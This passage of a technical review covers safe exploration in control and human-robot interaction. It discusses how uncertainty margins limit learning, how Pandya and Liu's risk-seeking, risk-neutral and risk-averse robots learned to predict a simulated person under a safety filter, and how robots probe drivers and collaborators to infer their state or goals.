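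The bonus controller ended with the most accurate knowledge of drag but had higher costs than the passive learner in all three scenarios. Once the range of possible drag values has shrunk to less than one hundredth of its original width, narrowing it further can hardly enlarge the safe set. A smaller bonus might have performed better; Naveed and colleagues note that such methods are sensitive to the bonus's weight.

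The tests provide little evidence about the budget's effect. Dual-gatekeeper used none of it in the first scenario and at most about 6 per cent in the others, so the limit probably never forced it to reject a useful detour. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), the conference version of this work, also leaves open how much a given reduction in uncertainty lowers the mission cost.

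### Which measurements move the boundary

The safe set grows only if the controller reduces the uncertainty that determines the set's boundary. In the first wind example, a reading taken anywhere does this because d is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the wind varies with position and is described by a Gaussian process with a standard deviation of 1 and a kernel width of 1. Before taking any measurements, the controller may stand still at any position up to 7, where there is just enough room for its margin of 3.

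Suppose the vehicle measures the wind precisely and finds that it exerts no push. A measurement at position 6 moves the boundary only from 7 to about 7.3, but a measurement at position 7 moves it to about 7.85. A second measurement, at this new boundary, moves it to about 8.5. The safe set grows mainly through measurements at its edge, so a controller that stays well inside never learns enough to go much further.

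A controller cannot locate some constraints from safe data alone. Suppose the wind is known, but the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between positions 8 and 12. If a sensor reports only whether the vehicle has crossed the limit, its reading is the same at every position up to 8, so the controller learns nothing about the limit by staying there. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range would find the limit to within 0.5 in three tests, but each test has an even chance of crossing it. A sensor that measures the distance to the limit would let the controller locate it without crossing it.

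ActSafe and SageDynX both assume that the designer has specified the constraints and that only the dynamics are unknown, so their results do not show that a controller can learn what counts as unsafe without making a mistake.

The strength of an action can also matter more for a strict guarantee than for an average. In the scalar system with Gaussian noise, many weak actions can give as much information as one strong one. Suppose instead that the noise can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, and the controller must allow for the worst case. By the consistency condition that Naveed and colleagues use, a wrong value of b can remain plausible if it lies within 1/u of the true one, which is a distance of 1 for u = 1 and 10 for u = 0.1. Repeating the weak action a hundred times doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the noise could be the same each time.

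### When the permitted risk is too low to learn

A stricter safety requirement can prevent the controller from collecting the data that would let it meet the requirement. In the original wind example, suppose the vehicle has no gauge and can measure d only by taking a forward step of at least 0.4. At x = 8 with s = 0.5, a margin of three standard deviations allows a step of 0.5, so the controller can measure d, but a margin of four standard deviations allows no forward step.

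The stricter margin reduces the permitted risk from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 32,000. It would still allow a step of 1.6 if the controller could reduce s to 0.1, but the controller can't collect the data it needs to do that while it stays at x = 8. If it can retreat to x = 7, it may take a step of 1 there, learn the value of d and return with a smaller margin.

Sometimes a controller can't test an unfamiliar action somewhere safer first. Suppose a robot starts by treating every failure probability for an unfamiliar route as equally likely. After n successful demonstrations and no failures, it predicts a failure on the next attempt with probability 1/(n + 2). If the limit on that probability is 5 per cent, the robot needs 18 demonstrations before it may use the route. If the limit is 1 per cent, it needs 98. With fewer, it never tries the route, so its estimate never changes, even if the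 route is perfectly safe.

A limit of zero on the probability of failure is usually impossible to meet. Lew and colleagues point out that models of this type often predict an unbounded range of outcomes, so every action has some chance of failure. To guarantee no failures, designers have to assume that disturbances are bounded, as the strict version of Dual-gatekeeper does, and the guarantee then depends on those bounds.

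An alternative to loosening the limit for every situation is a margin that depends on the quality of the data, which can stay wide where the controller knows little and shrink where it knows more. A fixed margin of 1.5 is far wider than necessary when the data are good and s = 0.1, but when the data are poor and s = 1, the wind exceeds it in 6.7 per cent of cases. A margin of 3s keeps the risk at 0.135 per cent in both cases.

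An adaptive margin is safe only if s is correct. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 but the model's estimate is 0.1, perhaps because the errors in its readings were not independent, the controller uses a margin of 0.3. The safe set looks as large as it would after successful learning, but the wind exceeds the margin in 27 per cent of cases.

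## The three policies compared: a robot learning to predict a person

Pandya and Liu ran risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking policies on the same simulated robot, with the same learning rule and safety filter. The robot shares a flat space with one person and learns to predict that person's next position and velocity. "Risk" in their study means the chance of a wrong prediction, so the three policies do not correspond to values of σ. Pandya and Liu expected the risk-seeking policy to learn the best model, the filter to make learning less efficient, and active exploration to help most when the robot did not know how the person would react to it.

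### The simulated person

No real people took part. The simulated person heads for a goal and keeps away from the robot, according to the formula

u_H = −K₁(x_H − x_G) + (γ/d²)·K₂(x_H − x_R)

The states of the person, the goal and the robot are x_H, x_G and x_R, each with a position and a velocity. The distance between person and robot is d, and K₁ and K₂ are fixed gains. The first term pulls the person towards the goal, and the second pushes the person away from the robot. The part of the push due to the difference in position is proportional to 1/d, since that difference has length d. The number γ sets how strongly the robot influences the person, and it is 30 in most of the experiments.

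The person's next state is

next x_H = A·x_H + B·u_H

The robot's model has the same form but starts with wrong values for matrix A, matrix B or both. The robot corrects them at every step by recursive least squares with a forgetting factor. If only A is unknown, the robot has intrinsic uncertainty, because it doesn't know the part of the person's motion that is independent of the robot's actions. If only B is unknown, it has interactive uncertainty, because the robot affects the person only through u_H.

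The two kinds are not completely separate in this model, because B multiplies both the goal's pull and the robot's push. A robot that stays far away can still learn something about B by watching the person walk to the goal, but mainly about the directions in which the goal pulls.

### The safety filter

The filter calculates an index from the distance d and its rate of change ḋ:

index = d_min² + ρ − d² − k·ḋ

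Here d_min is the smallest permitted distance, ρ is a margin and k is a positive constant. The index is positive if the robot and the person are too close or are approaching each other too fast. For example, with d_min = 1, ρ = 0 and k = 2, the index at a distance of two metres is −3 if both are standing still and 1 if the gap is closing at two metres per second. Whenever the index is zero or more, the filter allows only accelerations that make it fall at least as fast as a set rate.

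The rate also depends on the person's movement, which the robot can only predict, so the filter adds a margin of three standard deviations of the predicted rate. The requirement then holds with at least 99.7 per cent probability at each step if the covariance is correct. Uncertainty also increases ρ, so the filter acts earlier around a person the robot predicts poorly.

This design comes from *Safe Exploration* (Liu and Tomizuka, 2015), which compares it with an earlier filter that used a constant margin. In a test described in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (Liu, 2017), a volunteer used a trackpad to steer the "person" across a screen while a simulated vehicle tried to reach its goal. With the constant margin, the vehicle accelerated at once and then had to brake, which Liu calls "move and modify". With the adaptive margin, it waited about 50 steps before accelerating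 and then drove more smoothly, which Liu calls "move only if confident". Both versions kept the required distance.

In another of Liu's tests, several volunteers steered simulated people around a robot, and one simulated person came into view from behind another. The robot had no data on the newcomer and was so uncertain about them that it moved away. A filter of this type keeps a robot away from unfamiliar people even if the robot's policy ignores uncertainty. Pandya and Liu's risk-neutral robot combines this type of filter with a policy that ignores uncertainty, so its overall behaviour is somewhat averse to uncertainty.

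### The three policies

The risk-neutral policy steers the robot towards its goal and learns from whatever happens on the way. The risk-seeking policy chooses the action that maximises the norm, or overall size, of the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates two steps ahead, while the risk-averse policy minimises it. Both use the covariance two steps ahead because an action changes the robot's state one step later, and the person's reaction to that state affects the covariance only at the step after.

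Each run lasted 100 steps. Pandya and Liu averaged the results over 10 random combinations of starting positions and goals, and ran each policy with and without the filter. They recorded runtime error, held-out error and the number of times the filter intervened.

### Results for each kind of uncertainty

With intrinsic uncertainty, the three policies performed almost identically, and the filter made no difference to learning. This follows from the model, because the person's movements provide the data about A wherever the robot goes.

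The policies differed clearly when the uncertainty was interactive. The risk-averse robot moved away from the person, and its runtime error fell to a low level sooner than that of the other two, but its held-out error was the highest of the three. It hardly influenced the person from a distance, so it could predict the person's path without learning how the person reacts to a nearby robot. The risk-seeking robot stayed close and had a much lower held-out error than the risk-neutral one.

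Staying close also made the filter intervene more often, as the average counts per run show:

| Unknown to the robot | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves (A) | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts (B) | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Last layer of a neural network | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

When both A and B were unknown, the held-out errors followed the same pattern as with interactive uncertainty, and the risk-seeking robot again had the lowest error.

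In the last case, a four-layer neural network replaced the linear model. Pandya and Liu trained it on simulated people with γ = 50 and then tested it with a person whose γ was 30, so that it had something to learn. During the test, the robot adjusted only the weights of the last layer, so it could use the same least-squares method. *SERoCS* (2018), an earlier project on industrial robots, also tracked the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions of human motion in this way.

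The risk-seeking robot again ended with the best model and the risk-averse robot with the worst. But held-out error rose slightly during the runs, which Pandya and Liu attribute to the network forgetting some of its earlier training as it adapted to recent data. Part of the risk-seeking robot's advantage may therefore be that its network forgot less. The risk-averse robot also had a slightly higher runtime error than the others, unlike in the linear case. Pandya and Liu suggest that it moved away to positions far outside the network's training data.

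The paper labels the spreads of the intervention counts as standard deviations, but they look more like standard errors. It gives 0.9 ± 0.09 for the risk-averse robot with interactive uncertainty, but whole-number counts that average 0.9 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.3. The difference between 19.7 and 6.3 is clear either way, but in the neural-network case, the difference between 7.2 and 4.2 is clear only if the spreads are standard deviations.

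### What the filter costs

With interactive uncertainty, the filter slightly raised held-out error for all three policies, most for the risk-seeking one. It intervened in about a fifth of the risk-seeking robot's steps and changed its path drastically, pushing the robot away from the positions where it would have learned most. The filter also raised held-out error for all three policies when both A and B were unknown, and for the risk-seeking and risk-averse robots with the neural network.

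How much the safety filter limits learning depends on how strongly the person reacts from outside the minimum distance. At γ = 30, the person hardly responds to a robot outside that distance, so the robot has to come close to learn. At γ = 70, the person still responds noticeably there, and the filter had no significant effect on held-out error under any of the policies. By the formula for u_H, raising γ from 30 to 70 makes the positional part of the push 2.3 times as strong at every distance. Information grows with the square of the push, so the robot gets 5.4 times as much from the same place.

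### The size of the safe set

Pandya and Liu also measured how many states the robot could reach in one step using actions that the filter allows. At γ = 30, the risk-averse robot could reach the most states. The risk-seeking robot could reach about as many as the risk-neutral one, despite having a better model. At γ = 70, the risk-seeking and risk-averse robots could both reach more states than the risk-neutral one. Pandya and Liu attribute this to the risk-seeking robot's better predictions and the risk-averse robot's distance from the person.

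As with the vehicle on a track, the set can grow when the robot learns or when it retreats, and retreating has an especially large effect in this filter. When the index is negative, the filter imposes no restriction, and only the robot's motor limits determine which states it can reach. A robot far enough from the person therefore has the largest possible set, even if its model of the person is useless.

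In this study, only the result at γ = 70 directly supports the claim that exploring near a person makes the filter less conservative, and Pandya and Liu call this analysis preliminary. They measured the sets wherever each robot was, so we cannot separate the two causes from the sizes alone.

### What else differs between the policies

Only the risk-neutral policy has a goal, so comparing it with the risk-seeking policy does not isolate the effect of the attitude to uncertainty. A cleaner design would give all three policies the same task cost and add the uncertainty term with a positive, zero or negative weight.

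The risk-averse robot probably learned less because it had no task to perform. A cautious robot that had to hand someone a tool could not keep running away, so it would learn at least something about how people react to it. Without a task, the experiment also can't show whether a better model would have improved the two active policies' performance enough to justify the exploration needed to learn it.

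The risk-seeking robot learned a better model than the risk-neutral robot, even though the held-out tests used the same kind of goal-directed run that the risk-neutral robot trained on. This makes the result for the risk-seeking robot more convincing.

### What the covariance objective rewards

Pandya and Liu describe the risk-seeking policy as exploring uncertain states to try to reduce uncertainty later, but its formula seems to conflict with this description. An informative action makes the person's next movement harder to predict, but it leaves less uncertainty about the parameters after the robot has observed that movement. The formula maximises this remaining uncertainty, so one would expect the policy to avoid informative actions.

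The calculation is short for a single unknown parameter. Let S be the variance that the algorithm tracks for its estimate, W the noise variance, and F the learning gain, which controls how far the estimate moves in response to an error. Let φ be the regressor, the known quantity that multiplies the parameter, as u_H multiplies B. With a forgetting factor of 1 and no drift, Pandya and Liu's equations reduce to

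new F = F/(1 + φ²F)

new S = (S + F²φ²W)/(1 + φ²F)²

In the numerator, S is the old uncertainty and F²φ²W is the noise the update adds to the estimate. In Bayesian regression the gain matches the uncertainty, so F = S/W, and the second formula becomes the variance update from the first section. Maximising S would then mean choosing φ = 0 and learning nothing, and minimising it would mean choosing the most informative regressor available, but the simulated robots did the opposite.

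However, the algorithm stores F and S separately, so they need not match. When φ is small,

new S ≈ S + φ²F·(FW − 2S)

so a small regressor raises the tracked variance only if FW, the gain times the noise variance, is more than twice S. The table shows the new variance when S = W = 1.

| Regressor φ | Matched gain, F = 1 | Large gain, F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
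| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With a gain of 4, the algorithm reacts too strongly to errors, which are mostly noise when the regressor is weak. This makes the estimate worse, so the rise to 1.33 does not mean that the robot has found something worth learning.

This exception is also brief. The variance is highest when φ²F = 1 − 2S/(FW), which in the example gives φ ≈ 0.35. A step with that φ changes F to 2.67 and S to 1.33, so FW is exactly 2S, and from then on φ = 0 gives the highest variance. A forgetting factor below 1 can bring the exception back, because when the robot learns nothing, the gain grows but the tracked variance doesn't. With a factor of 0.98, which Liu uses in one example, a matched gain would cross the threshold after 34 steps with φ = 0. The algorithm's allowance for drift has the opposite effect, because it adds most to the variance when the robot learns least.

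Liu set the noise covariance, the drift rate and the initial values by hand, and warns that the method could become unstable for complicated dynamics. Pandya and Liu do not report the values they used, so it is unclear whether their runs met the condition. The norm of a whole matrix may also behave differently from a single variance. The calculation therefore does not show that their results are wrong, but it is still unclear why maximising this norm drew the robot towards the person.

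Even a robot that avoids information could have a reason to come close to the person. Suppose K₁ = K₂ and γ = 30, the person is 10 metres from the goal, and the robot stands 3 metres ahead of them on the direct route. The positional parts of the pull and the push then cancel, so the positional part of u_H is zero. A robot that spent the whole run in such positions would learn little about B, but the risk-seeking robot had the lowest held-out error.

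The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a robot learns more about a person's reactions by staying close than by running away. It is weaker evidence for the objective that produced this behaviour, because a different gain or noise level might reverse the behaviour. Maximising the predicted variance of the person's next state, φ²S + W, would be a safer objective for this model, because this variance increases with the strength of the regressor whatever the gain is. Curious iLQR also uses the uncertainty of the predicted next state, but as a weight on deviations from its plan.

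### Probing drivers

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) used the opposite sign. Its self-driving car plans the actions that it predicts will leave the least entropy in its belief about whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. Under Pandya and Liu's formulas this would count as risk-averse, because it minimises future uncertainty, yet it makes the car move towards people.

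Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave alike, so it learns nothing. Suppose that if it edges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 82 per cent if the driver brakes, and the probability that the driver is distracted rises to 89 per cent if not. Edging in therefore reduces the expected entropy to 0.60 bits.

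The car predicts these reactions by assuming that drivers know its plan and respond in the way that suits them best. Sadigh and colleagues learned a driver's priorities from recorded driving, and put less weight on avoiding collisions in the model of a distracted driver. The car's objective also includes its ordinary driving goals, partly so that it keeps avoiding collisions while it probes.

Eight people then drove in a simulator while paying attention or playing a game on a phone. The car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into a junction. Its belief about the driver was more accurate than that of a car that only observed, whether the driver was attentive or distracted. When a driver failed to react, the car backed off. The observing car stayed where it was at the junction, so it had little to learn from.

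This result is probably less certain than the reported statistics imply. An F value of 3,080 from eight people suggests that the analysis treated many moments of the same drive as separate observations. The study also measured the accuracy of the belief, not whether the car drove better as a result.

Later researchers looked for other ways to balance probing against the task. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) used recorded human driving to guide the robot's exploration. Ten licensed drivers each performed a task eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, which gave 160 recordings. Because the drivers were acting, their two styles may have been easier to tell apart than those of real aggressive and conservative drivers.

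*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead applies Feldbaum's dual control to robots that interact with people. The robot therefore probes only if it expects this to improve its performance on the task, and there is no weight to tune.

### Strangers, crowds and shared tasks

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended probing to groups. The robot estimates three of each person's personality traits from how they walk, and it tends to approach the people whose traits are most uncertain. In Liu's crowd test, the same kind of uncertainty made the robot move away from people, because it affected the safety filter rather than an exploration objective.

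In the simulations, active probing reduced the error of the personality estimates by 29 per cent on average compared with a robot that did not seek interactions. The benefit depended on how crowded the space was. In one of the two settings, probing halved the error with one person present but reduced it by only 13 per cent with 100. People in a dense crowd constantly have to avoid one another, so even a passive robot sees plenty of informative behaviour.

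The robot's uncertainty fell by 80 per cent on average, much further than its error. With five people in the same setting, the entropy of its belief was almost zero, but its mean squared error was still 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the passive robot. This suggests overconfidence, though the robot chose from a limited list of candidate personalities, and part of the error could arise because none of them closely matched the person.

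Ji and colleagues also tested their robot with 20 adults, who each steered a figure through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds and completed a standard personality questionnaire. The robot's estimates correlated moderately with the questionnaire results (0.47). When the researchers divided the participants into an aggressive and a shy group, the robot classified 70 per cent correctly. Assigning everyone to the larger group would have been right for 55 per cent, only three people fewer. All the participants met the active robot, so the test doesn't show how much they would have revealed to a passive one.

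When a robot shares a task with someone, it often helps to know what the person is trying to make or reach. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers the person towards situations in which different goals call for different next actions. People mix batter for both pancakes and muffins, so watching someone mix hardly helps the robot tell which they are making. It can tell when they reach for a pan or a muffin tin. For each situation, the program compares the actions it would expect under every pair of possible goals and adds up the differences. The planner weighs this total against progress on the task.

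Ghose and colleagues criticise methods that maximise information gain without enough regard for the person's true goal, because such a robot makes many wrong moves while it learns the goal. The criticism also applies to Pandya and Liu's risk-seeking policy, which has no task term. In cooking tasks with up to 30 possible meals, the robot of Ghose and colleagues identified the person's goal earlier and more accurately than the alternatives. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, it caught the hider sooner than a robot that explored at random or one that approached the hider whenever it could see them. They also demonstrated both tasks on real robots. The method needs a list of possible goals in advance and assumes the person does not change goals during the task.

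*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a model of people's reactions with real users. The robot predicts what the person will do given its own planned movements, and uses these predictions to choose its goals and a safe path. In a collaborative task, this improved both the measured results and the users' experience. The test evaluated the benefit of having such a model, whereas the 2022 simulation studied how to collect the data for one.

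Most of these methods assume that the quantity they estimate is fixed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), which found benefits from probing in driving simulations, lists relaxing this assumption as future work. The assumption matters because, as Sadigh and colleagues note, a defensive driver may become aggressive if the car keeps probing. They also had not tested whether people would accept being probed. If probing changes the person, the robot ends up with an accurate model of how people behave when a robot provokes them, which may differ from how they behave when it is only doing its task.
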